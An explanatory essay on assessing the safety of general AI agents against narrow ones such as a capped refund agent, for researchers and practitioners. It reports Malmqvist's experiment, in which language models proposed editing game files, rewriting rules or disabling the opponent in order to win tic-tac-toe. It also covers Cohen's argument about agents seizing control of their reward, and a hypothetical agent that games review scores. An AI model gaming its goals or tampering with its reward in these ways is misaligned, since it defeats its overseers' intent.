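# Assessing the Safety of AI Agents That Can Take Any Action a Person Can

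## Narrow agents and general agents: what each can do

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Most of today's agents consist of a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which reads and writes text) connected to other software that lets it look things up, send messages, run programs or move money. Before a company deploys an agent, someone has to assess its safety by judging what harm it could do, how likely that harm is and what would keep it within bounds. This assessment is very different depending on whether the assessor can list everything the agent can do. Some agents have only four possible actions, but for an agent with a web browser, an email account and a payment card, the best an assessor can write is something like "whatever a person at a computer could do".

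Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree that depends on how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how far it makes its own plans, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which arguably includes a thermostat. One from 2023 requires steady progress towards goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The definitions differ mostly over planning and independence, but all of them include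 acting, so an assessor worried about harm can start there.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers enable it to act by wrapping it in ordinary software, which Toner and colleagues call scaffolding. This software gives the model a prompt, converts its reply into a command that an outside system accepts, and passes back the result. A tool is a function that the agent can call through the scaffolding to read or change something outside the model, for example to fetch the record of an order or refund it. The action set, usually called the action space in technical papers, is everything an agent can do in a given deployment.

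Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the action space as a set $\mathcal{A}$. At each step $t$ the agent has an instruction $i$ from its user and an observation $o_t$ (a screenshot, say), and it picks an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i), \qquad a_t \in \mathcal{A}$$

$\pi$ is the policy, the rule that gives each available action a probability. The notation separates two things that people ordinarily conflate when they talk about "what an AI can do." The model and its training largely determine $\pi$, meaning which actions the agent tends to pick and how well it picks them. Whoever sets up the deployment determines the available actions, $\mathcal{A}$, by granting or withholding tools.

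A narrow agent can take only a fixed set of actions, which an assessor can list in full. The set of actions available to a general agent is open-ended and approaches everything a person could do by using a computer or asking others.

### From a joystick to the whole screen

For a long time the best-known agents played games, which have short lists of moves. They were often tested on the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. Its joystick registers nine positions, and the fire button doubles that to eighteen possible actions (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*). The game Breakout needs only four. The effective choice is often smaller than the number of actions suggests. In *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, Nelson (2021) enumerated the first million distinct states of each of 103 games and found that in many of them a player could on average reach barely more than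 one new state from any given moment.

The word "general" was already in use at this stage, with a different meaning. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built the Atari test platform described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* to evaluate "general agents", meaning programs that could cope with many different games. Such a program is still a narrow agent in the sense used here, because no game offers it more than the eighteen events.

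Programs that play board games choose from longer lists of moves. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, had 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 moves to choose from in Go, one for each point on the board plus a pass. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) encodes a move as the square where the piece stands and one of 73 ways of moving it, which gives 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 moves. Most of these are illegal in any given position (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) puts the number of possible chess moves at around fifty). Silver and colleagues therefore set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescaled the rest, so AlphaZero could not make an illegal move even if its network gave that move a high probability.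 The number of possible games of Go is astronomically large, but every game consists of moves from the same list of 362.

An agent can have a long, or even infinite, list of actions without being general. Farebrother and Castro replaced the eighteen Atari events with continuous input, consisting of an angle and a distance from the centre for the stick and a value for the button. This allows infinitely many inputs, but each still triggers one of the same eighteen events because the console responds only to those.

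*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes an intermediate case, Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. Depending on context, Gato output text, button presses or turning forces for the joints of a robot arm, and it reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of the tasks. But each game or robot had its own set of allowed actions, so while Gato played Atari it could only press Atari buttons.

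Giving models the interface that people use greatly widened the range of actions an agent can take. Sager and colleagues sort the actions of computer-using agents into four kinds: mouse, touch and keyboard input at screen coordinates; commands aimed at a particular element of a page, such as a search button; "task-tailored" actions, such as a ready-made command for sending an email; and code that the agent writes and the computer runs. Task-tailored actions are easier for a model to learn, since one call replaces a string of clicks, but programmers often have to write them by hand. Mouse and keyboard input needs no such work and can operate nearly any program with a screen. Largely for this reason, Sager and colleagues recommend low-level control to people who want to build general-purpose agents. A general agent can therefore take less work to build than a narrow one.

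OpenAI took this route in January 2025. The system in its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) received screenshots, reasoned about the next step and responded with clicks, scrolling or typing. It repeated this until it judged the task complete or needed the user's input. OpenAI called screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface". That agent is no longer in use. Google has since built the same ability into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, for browsers, phones and desktops, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The best score in that article on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, is 83.4 percent, compared with OpenAI's 38.1 in 2025 and a human baseline of 72.4. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, considers the problem mostly solved by the models of September 2026. He is a consultant reporting on a few simple examples of his own, which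 are weak evidence for "solved", but they do suggest that working agents of this kind are now ordinary commercial products.

A computer-using agent can only click, scroll and type, so it has fewer kinds of input than a chess program has kinds of move. But the same click may open a menu or send a deposit to a landlord, depending on what is on the screen. An assessor therefore learns almost nothing from a complete list of inputs and needs a list of effects instead. The two lists are practically identical for a Go program, but a general agent's effects depend on every website and program it can reach.

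### The refund agent and its general counterpart

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle complaints. This refund agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, refund up to $50, send one of the template replies that staff wrote, or pass the case to a person. If a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken, the agent can refund the $40, send the template apology, or pass the case on. It has no other way to respond, regardless of what the customer writes or how the model reasons.

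The templates are an important limit on what the model can do. If it could write its own letters, it could promise the customer a free replacement, give her bad advice about wiring, or talk her out of her complaint. "Send a reply" would still be a single action on the list, but it would no longer restrict the model much.

The same model becomes a general agent when the shop gives it a browser, an email account, a command line (a window where typed instructions run programs) and a payment card. To deal with the broken kettle, it could refund the customer through the shop's website, buy a replacement from a competitor, write to the courier, run a script to find everyone else who bought from the same batch, or pay a freelancer to phone and apologise. The shop didn't specify any of these actions in advance, though some of them are good ideas.

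Toner and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast, between a personal assistant that must book particular services through dedicated channels and one with free access to the internet through its user's browser. *Real-world domain*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more extreme example. A robotic driver normally steers, accelerates and brakes to reach its destination. If it instead ran a hedge fund and used the earnings to hire a human driver, it would be choosing from everything that can be done in the real world. The entry distinguishes this range of options from the realism of the environment. A system that copes with deer and burst tyres on real roads, using only the steering wheel and pedals, is still choosing from a short list of actions. The hedge fund is an exaggerated case, but the same point applies to the shop, where the general agent already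 holds the card it would need to hire somebody.

### Autonomy, goals and skill are separate matters

An agent that can attempt any kind of task doesn't necessarily act on its own or perform well, though these three properties are easily confused. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scheme that helps keep them separate by grading agents on four scales, each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At A.1, the system performs a single automated task and its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts) directly oversees everything else. At A.3, it handles most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.5, nobody oversees it. Efficacy is the power to change the surroundings. It combines the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with constrained powers in the physical world is rated E.3,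 and so is one with intermediate powers that works through human intermediaries. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim pursued directly to goals the agent generates for itself. Generality is breadth of competence, from one speciality, such as a single game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scales to four real systems. Their scheme has no entry for the action set, so the table adds one.

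| System | Available actions | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Moves on a Go board | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Text replies to a user | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Text, browser control, other tool calls | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | Steering, acceleration, braking | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

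The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems, but only a handful of controls. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss far more subjects, but it had the lowest autonomy and could only write back. It has the same generality level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although only Claude could operate a browser. None of the four scales therefore measures the size of the action set, though it affects efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a "limited suite of actions" as one reason an agent may have only a minor impact. A "general agent", meaning one with an open action set, need not score high on their scale of generality.

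Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, acknowledge that some accounts connect autonomy with the range of actions open to an agent, its "degrees of freedom". By that definition, the general agent is more autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to define autonomy as freedom from outside direction. That seems the better choice for safety assessment, because limiting what an agent can do is a different remedy from directing it more closely. The shop can limit the agent's actions by taking away the payment card, or reduce its autonomy by having a person approve every purchase.

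A general agent has little autonomy if a member of staff checks each email, command and payment before it takes effect. OpenAI released its 2025 agent in roughly this form. It trained the model to ask for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email, and required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as webmail. The refund agent is narrow, but it could run all night with nobody reading the cases it doesn't pass on. It might give out a great many undeserved refunds before morning, though none above $50.

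The two properties affect each other in practice. To approve the refund agent's payments, a person compares a sum with an order. Approving the general agent's commands may mean reviewing forty lines of code at the end of a long shift, in which case human approval is a weaker safeguard.

An agent's action set doesn't determine how complex its goal is, either. The general agent may only need to find the courier's opening hours, while the Waymo car has to balance safety, speed and comfort with very few controls. An agent can also be highly skilled with a limited action set. AlphaZero chose from a closed list of moves and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

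Of the scales, efficacy fits the general agent least well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, mediated ones (where a human has to carry out the effect) and physical ones (where the agent handles tangible objects). A card payment fits none of these, because it is real, may need no human to complete it, and moves no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy scale as initial guidance and suggest adding factors such as speed and reversibility, which would help. They also stress that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. The shop's two agents are an example, and an assessor who graded only the model could not tell them apart.

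### What "anything a person can do" covers today

The general agent can do roughly what a person at a desk can. It can't lift a box or check by hand whether the kettle's lid fits. Physical acts like these mostly need a robot or a person, and the shop's agent has no robot, but it can find a person to do them. Toner and colleagues point out that a system confined to the internet may hire people through online platforms or order goods to an address, so it can affect the physical world without a robot. Whether the agent has the legal authority to bind the shop to such a purchase is a separate question from whether it can place the order.

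Developers also restrict general agents in two ways. OpenAI blocked its 2025 agent from certain websites, including many gambling sites and drug retailers, and separately trained the model to decline banking transactions. In the notation above, the block removes actions from $\mathcal{A}$. The training changes $\pi$ so that a bank transfer is unlikely, but the agent still has the mouse and keyboard it would need to make one. An assessor should record the two restrictions differently because the trained refusal holds only as long as the model behaves as its developers intended.

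An agent can have access to an action and still perform it badly. At the 2024 workshop, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In trials published in January 2025, OpenAI had its agent look for a concert hall in London. The agent succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the prompt specified the hours and mentioned the website's filters, and in three of ten when it didn't. Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and it never recovers from one, it completes a fifty-step task about 60 percent of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). That estimate is too low for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, and current models are considerably better than those of 2024 and early 2025.

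An action still belongs on the list even if the agent performs it clumsily. The agent in Washington did make a reservation, and a badly chosen purchase still spends the shop's money. Skill can also improve from one model to the next without any change to the tools, so an action that the general agent does badly this month may work well after an update that nobody at the shop requested.

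## The argument that an open action set cannot be checked in advance

An assessor who can't finish listing what the shop's general agent could do may simply need more time. Some AI safety researchers think the problem is worse than that, and that no amount of checking before release could show such an agent to be safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent works in surroundings so complicated that nobody can go through every strategy open to it, or prove that a particular harm is out of its reach.
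2. If developers forbid the harmful actions they can think of, similar actions remain, and an agent pursuing a goal will tend to find them.
3. Approving actions one at a time doesn't help, because harmless actions can add up to a harmful sequence.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will find a harmful strategy if one exists and serves its goal.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, on capability. The others already hold, to some degree, for agents that companies use today.

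### Chess on paper and chess in a room

Writers on AI alignment call a domain (the setting in which an agent acts) "rich" if it meets two conditions. First, its strategies are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best ones by searching. Second, people can't easily use what they know about how the domain works to put a firm limit on what can happen there or on what a clever player could achieve. Whether a domain is rich depends on who is checking, so it may be rich for a child but not for a mathematician.

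Tic-tac-toe, considered only as a set of rules, isn't rich. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* uses it as an example of a case where programmers can be certain. If they make a program avoid the centre square, they can check the other eight and be sure that none of them serves almost the same purpose. Chess is harder to classify. Nobody can search all its strategies, but its rules set firm limits. No sequence of moves can take money out of the opponent's bank account, and a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one.

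When two people play chess across a wooden board, a player who wants to win has more options than playing good moves. She can choose moves that are likely to confuse this particular opponent. She can also annoy him, offer him sweets to lose, bribe the referee, drug his coffee, or swap two pieces when he looks away. The rules of chess don't cover most of this, and writing rules that excluded all of it would take a long time. Physical surroundings can also offer options that nobody had considered. Engineers once used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to design a clock circuit, and it produced one that worked by acting as a radio.

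AlphaZero played chess by choosing from 4,672 encoded moves. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, explains that programmers can give a chess program exact code for the effects of its moves. An agent that acts in the world has to learn the effects of its actions because, as he puts it, "I don't have a program for the real world."

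If the shop's manager asks whether the refund agent can pay a customer $5,000 in one payment, an assessor can answer no and point to the $50 limit in the refund tool. This answer assumes that the tool works as written, so it is weaker than a theorem about bishops. Nobody can similarly rule out the general agent borrowing money in the shop's name, because they would need to know what every lender's website accepts and what every person the agent might write to would agree to do.

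### Forbidding an action leaves its neighbours

If the assessor can't list everything, the obvious fallback is to list the bad things and forbid those. Arbital's entry explains why this may fail. Let $U_i$ be the score by which an agent ranks its plans in round $i$, and $X_i$ the plan that comes out on top. The developers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

The penalty might be −100 for any plan in the forbidden category and zero for the rest. Plans outside the category keep their old scores, including those that resemble $X_i$ and scored nearly as well. The agent is therefore likely to choose a plan similar to $X_i$ that falls just outside the category's definition.

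Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. After an upgrade, it works out that giving people heroin would produce more happiness. When its programmers add a penalty for this, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers researching a new one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do that, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin willingly.

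The story requires three things. The agent must choose actions for their consequences, since otherwise it would not select a substitute because it has the same consequences. The domain must be rich enough to contain substitutes nobody thought of. And the developers must be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program chooses moves for their consequences but avoids the problem, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly and don't need to keep patching the definition. Most things people care about are much harder to define. For example, the single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary.

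Suppose the shop judges its general agent by the average score in customer reviews. The agent starts offering refunds to people who delete bad reviews, and the manager forbids it. The agent could then offer vouchers for "updating" a review, since a voucher isn't a refund. If she forbids vouchers too, the agent could ask every satisfied customer from the past year for a review, which would make the bad ones count for less. That might be acceptable, and the manager would have to decide whether her rule should cover it. She doesn't have this problem with the refund agent, because she can take away its refund tool and see that none of the three remaining tools pays anybody.

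People behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people often replace it with a very similar one that barely complies with the new law. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, but takes the pattern as a sign that the theory applies to at least some goal-seekers.

A commenter on the entry objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something minus a list of patches, because the design is plainly hopeless. The entry's author replied by proposing to state the conditions more clearly. The objection has some force for today's agents, because their developers train a model on a huge amount of human writing instead of writing out a score for happiness or for reviews. The model has probably learned from that writing that a voucher for changing a review is much the same as a refund for deleting one, and it may well treat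 both as forbidden. But the manager's instructions still have the form "raise the score, but don't do this", and she can't deduce from them how far the model will extend the prohibition. Arbital favours listing approved actions instead of forbidden ones, which amounts to making the agent narrower.

### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

A more careful assessor might accept only actions that are safe on their own. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), or *AI Agents Should be Regulated* for short, starts from this approach. People usually design an agent's action space, so they can exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and keep only those that are acceptable individually and in normal circumstances. They must still determine which sequences of these actions are acceptable.

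Suppose the general agent exports the addresses of customers with broken kettles to a spreadsheet. The file is too large to email, so the agent uploads it to a sharing site and posts the link on the courier's help forum, where the courier's staff answer questions about damaged parcels. Office workers do each of these things every day, but together these actions publish the home addresses of several hundred people.

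François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 experts, also warn that actions that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. They count the limited defences against "compositional attacks", in which someone exploits this deliberately, among the field's significant gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes failures that need no attacker, in which every step is reasonable but the sequence still ends badly. Tests of single steps can't detect these. In one example, a slight change to the model alters its choice at step 2 of a fifty-step task. Nobody looking at step 2 notices the change, but each later step depends on the ones before it, so the final result is completely different.

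*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes extending an agent's freedom gradually. An agent may take $T$ steps in a row without supervision once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ steps are acceptable from any starting point. This seems a sensible way to build trust, but evidence about every sequence would be hard to get. With twenty possible actions, allowing ten steps would require evidence about $20^9$ sequences of nine, or roughly 500 billion. In practice an assessor would have to test a sample and generalise from it, which still means judging what the agent is likely to do.

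### What to presume about a very capable agent

The argument so far establishes that harmful strategies may exist that nobody has listed, but not that an agent would find one or want to use it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to establish this further claim for one kind of agent, a reinforcement learner, which learns from experience which actions bring it reward.

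On the podcast, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward, and the agent is meant to learn how to improve the world. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The agent could test this by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. Its reward would go up, because reward has always depended on what the camera sees. The agent would then have a reason to control the camera and to stop people from taking the card away.

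Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the paper's six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can come up with hypotheses about unknown surroundings at least as well as a person.
2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal (the camera's reading) in favour of the goal its designers intended.
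4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart is possible, and costs little according to either of them.
5. If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player at a game, if winning is possible.

Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term, would end up killing everyone, because people would try to interfere with its reward and it would win.

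The fifth assumption ties this argument most closely to the size of the action set. Assessors normally want some reason to think an agent can do something before they worry about it. Cohen and his co-authors instead ask for a reason to think it can't. Such reasons are easy to find for a program that only outputs chess moves, but mostly not for an agent with a browser, email and money. However, failing to prove that something is impossible is weak evidence that any particular agent can do it. Nobody can prove that the shop's agent couldn't persuade a bank's directors to resign, but that possibility isn't worth worrying about. The assumption is much more plausible for the most capable agent possible than for one that still makes mistakes with library books.

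Cohen suggests that the fifth assumption could fail for an agent he has designed. The agent works in a sealed room with its human operator, and its task ends if anything threatens the seal. He thinks it would have so few ways to affect the outside world that theorists could produce the missing arguments that rule things out. He doesn't expect the method to be popular, because it would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly". He gives a 15 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least a tenth of the very advanced agents run by people who aren't trying to avoid his argument, and describes his figures as biased towards optimism.

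Critics have also objected that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. Cohen replies that an agent can master one unfamiliar video game after another only by working out what produces reward in each. That seems right for an agent that keeps learning from rewards while it works, but the shop's general agent probably doesn't, because companies usually finish training a model before they release it. Cohen himself suggests that agents that stop learning may be an exception to his argument, because they can't run the experiment with the card.

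*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that could avoid harms nobody listed. The agent keeps many models of the world and judges each action by the one that predicts the worst outcome. Even if an event has never happened, one of those models predicts that causing it would be worth nothing. The agent therefore picks a different action or, if every action looks that bad, defers to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an unprecedented catastrophe by itself, even one that people don't know how to describe.

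This is a counterexample to the idea that safety requires a complete list, but it is far from a working product. The shop's agent would presumably refer many new but harmless cases to the staff. On the podcast, Cohen says that he has been trying to get pessimistic learners to work in practice and that "it's tricky."

### An experiment with tic-tac-toe

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, used tic-tac-toe to test something close to the contrast between chess on paper and chess in a room. He asked three language models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1, to play from a lost position. The opponent, O, held squares 1, 3 and 5, which threatened both diagonals, and the model, playing X, could block only one.

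The prompt described the board and the computer files that made up the game, including one that recorded the position, one that contained the rules and one that controlled the opponent. The model could list, read or edit files, make a legal move, run the game or quit. Malmqvist counted any edit to the files as specification gaming, which means achieving the literal goal in a way the designer didn't intend. He also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the task. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model chose to edit a file.

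| System prompt | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim is to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Never considers a move that leads to a loss | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An "evil" player whose aim is to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Will do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| Always finds a "creative" way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| Average | 17.5 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

The most common edit changed the recorded position, for example by giving X two squares in a row. Some responses rewrote the rules so that a full board counted as a win for X, and in one response, o1 disabled the opponent's program. The prompt about never losing led the models to quit the game, which avoids a loss, in between 51 and 66 percent of responses.

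"Edit a file" was one item on a short list of commands, much like "send a reply" for a refund agent that can write its own letters. An assessor could have read the whole list and still not known what the models would do with it. But the table also counts against the simplest version of the argument. Every model had the edit command in every condition, and with no system prompt none of them used it. When Malmqvist told them only that their aim was to win, two of the three still never used it. The wording of the instruction made nearly all the difference to whether the models used the command.

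The study is small, and it measured what models said they would do. Each gave a single reply to a written description, and there was no game to tamper with. A prompt that explains how to edit files may also lead a model to propose editing them. Malmqvist has no human players for comparison and doesn't state how many times he ran each combination. His headline figure for the "creative" prompt is 77.3 percent, but his own results average 74.7. He suggests that models which reason better are more inclined to cheat, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now well out of date. The experiment does support the modest claim that ordinary language models, with no superhuman abilities, will sometimes propose going outside the game when they can't win by playing it.

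### Does the agent have to be superhuman?

The strongest versions of the argument are about machines far more capable than people. The usual claim that almost all real-world domains are rich is explicitly about superintelligence. Even for such a system, readers need only accept at least a one-in-three chance that it could do something people can't anticipate. Cohen says in his essay that he doesn't expect "merely human-level AI" to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to build something more advanced. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) rules out absolute guarantees of good outcomes on the grounds that they would need a complete and correct model of the world, a standard that would also prevent anyone from certifying a human plumber.

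But an agent doesn't need to outwit humanity to do something that one assessor forgot. The assessor may have two weeks and a checklist, while the agent will handle thousands of complaints, each slightly different, and may simply stumble on the forum post with the customers' addresses. For present systems, then, the premise should be that the agent may happen upon a harmful strategy, not that it will find one. This makes the likely harms smaller, such as lost money and leaked data, and makes their frequency something to measure, but the assessor's list is still incomplete. The 2016 paper also argues that even some confidence in an agent requires strong restrictions on its abilities and on where it operates.

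### People have an open action set too

A new employee with a laptop and a company card can do everything the general agent can do, and more. No employer lists those actions in advance. Businesses rely on employees fearing dismissal and prosecution, caring what others think of them, and finding most mischief more trouble than it's worth. If that is good enough for people, an open action set can't by itself make an agent unacceptable.

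This objection defeats the idea that an agent must be banned unless its actions can be listed in full, but it doesn't show that the restraints on an employee would work on an agent. A language model has no reason to dread being sacked by the shop, and if the agent breaks the law, people face the consequences. Time also limits it less, because it can write a thousand emails in the time an employee takes to write one. A fault in a widely used model may turn up in every business that uses it, whereas a dishonest employee usually affects only one shop.

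The comparison partly favours the agent. An assessor can put an agent through the same awkward afternoon a thousand times, with no memory of the previous attempts, and count how often it misuses the card, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. The restraints on the shop's owners also still apply, and give them a reason to limit and monitor the agent. The analogy supports using an agent under supervision and within limits, much as a shop would treat a new employee whose references it couldn't check.

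### What the number of sequences leaves out

People often support the argument with a calculation. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 10 steps has $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{13}$. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls exhaustive testing of long tasks "combinatorially intractable".

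The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument would imply that the refund agent can't be checked in advance either. That agent has only four tools, yet over 22 steps it has more than $10^{13}$ possible sequences. An assessor can still be certain, without testing any of them, that none pays out more than 22 × $50 = $1,100. The general agent is hard to check because no similar limit covers the things people worry about, not just because it has so many possible sequences.

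The calculation also treats every sequence as equally worth checking, but trained agents don't choose at random. If an agent picks the same sensible action 95 percent of the time at each step, it will follow one sequence out of the ten trillion about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Most of the others will never occur. An assessor who watches the agent handle a few hundred typical complaints can learn a good deal about how it will handle the next one.

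That reply works well for typical complaints and less well for rare ones. If one case in 100,000 goes badly wrong and the shop handles 1,000 cases a day, it should expect one such failure about every hundred days, and a few hundred tests would almost certainly miss the problem. A model's behavior can also change when its instructions change. In Malmqvist's experiment, changing only the system prompt took r1 from never editing the files to editing them 81 percent of the time. An assessor who had tested it only with the plain instruction would have told the manager that it never edited the files.

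*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty more to "weaker specifiability" than to the number of possible inputs. Testers can handle a huge range of inputs if they can sort them into classes and state what should happen in each, but with a general agent they often can't state what should happen. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise says that agents are harder to predict and test than conventional software because they may take a "non-predefined and indefinite set of actions".

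According to the military paper, researchers have recently mostly given up on covering every action. They look instead for evidence that the agent's access rules, its restrictions and the important properties of its action sequences hold up in realistic conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests testing selected "dangerous chains" of actions, measuring how long an agent runs before it breaks a rule, and retesting it on cases drawn from past incidents. For the shop, this could mean setting up situations that give the general agent a reason to borrow money or publish an address, and counting how often it does. The manager could use the results to estimate how likely the agent is to do these things under similar conditions, but to get a firm limit like the $50 one, she would have to take away some of its tools.

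## How systems with fixed actions are assessed, and which steps fail for general agents

Engineers were assessing machines long before anyone connected a language model to a refund system, and their usual procedure suits the refund agent well. An assessor:

1. states what the system is for and the conditions it will operate in;
2. lists everything it can do;
3. works out how each action could go wrong;
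4. puts a limit on the worst effect;
5. tests the system in the stated conditions;
6. accepts or rejects it.

Different industries have developed their own methods for parts of this procedure, and several of them carry over to software agents.

### Conditions, failures and controls

Makers of self-driving cars call the stated conditions the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the car to drive itself. On the car industry's scale of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their own autonomy scale, a level 4 car needs no human intervention under specific conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. The maker of a level 4 car can therefore make a claim it can test. If it designed a taxi for Phoenix, it has to show only that the taxi drives safely there and stops safely if conditions change, not that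 it can cross a mountain pass in snow. The refund agent's domain might be complaints in English about orders from the past 90 days, with ordinary software passing everything else to a person.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) deals with how things go wrong. It works from the bottom up: as *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) summarises it, the analyst goes through the possible failures of every component and predicts what each would lead to. The US Department of Defense issued a procedure for it in 1980, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a recent version for machine-learning pipelines. In a common industrial form, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), frequency ($O$, for occurrence) and difficulty of detection ($D$), then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

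$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

For the refund agent, an undeserved refund might score 2 × 6 × 5 = 60. If a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock, and the agent refunds $40 and closes the case without telling anyone, that failure might score 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. These scores are invented, but they show that the exercise is worth doing even for an agent with four tools, because the failure that most needs attention here costs the shop only $40.

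System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for accidents that happen without anything breaking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and poor control among parts that are working as designed. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then works from losses (what must not happen) to hazards (conditions that could lead to a loss), to unsafe control actions, and finally to constraints that would prevent them. A control action can be unsafe because the controller omits it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Suppose a customer complains about the same kettle by email and by chat, and the agent refunds $40 each time. Both decisions were reasonable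 given the information the agent had, and the payment system worked, but the shop paid twice. The constraint is that the refund tool must pay only once per order.

### What the cap on refunds guarantees

If the shop handles at most 10,000 cases a day, and the tool pays at most $50 per case, the most the agent can pay out is

$$10{,}000 \times \$50 = \$500{,}000 \text{ a day.}$$

This limit holds whatever the model decides, even if customers trick it, an update makes it worse, or it approves every request it receives. The assessor doesn't need to understand the model, which helps because hardly anyone does.

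She does need to check some ordinary software. The tool must apply the $50 limit to the total refunded in each case, because otherwise the agent could pay $50 several times. The shop's system must also stop opening cases at 10,000. If a fraudster can open 100,000 overnight, the limit rises to $5 million. She can test this by requesting $50.01, requesting the same refund twice and submitting case number 10,001.

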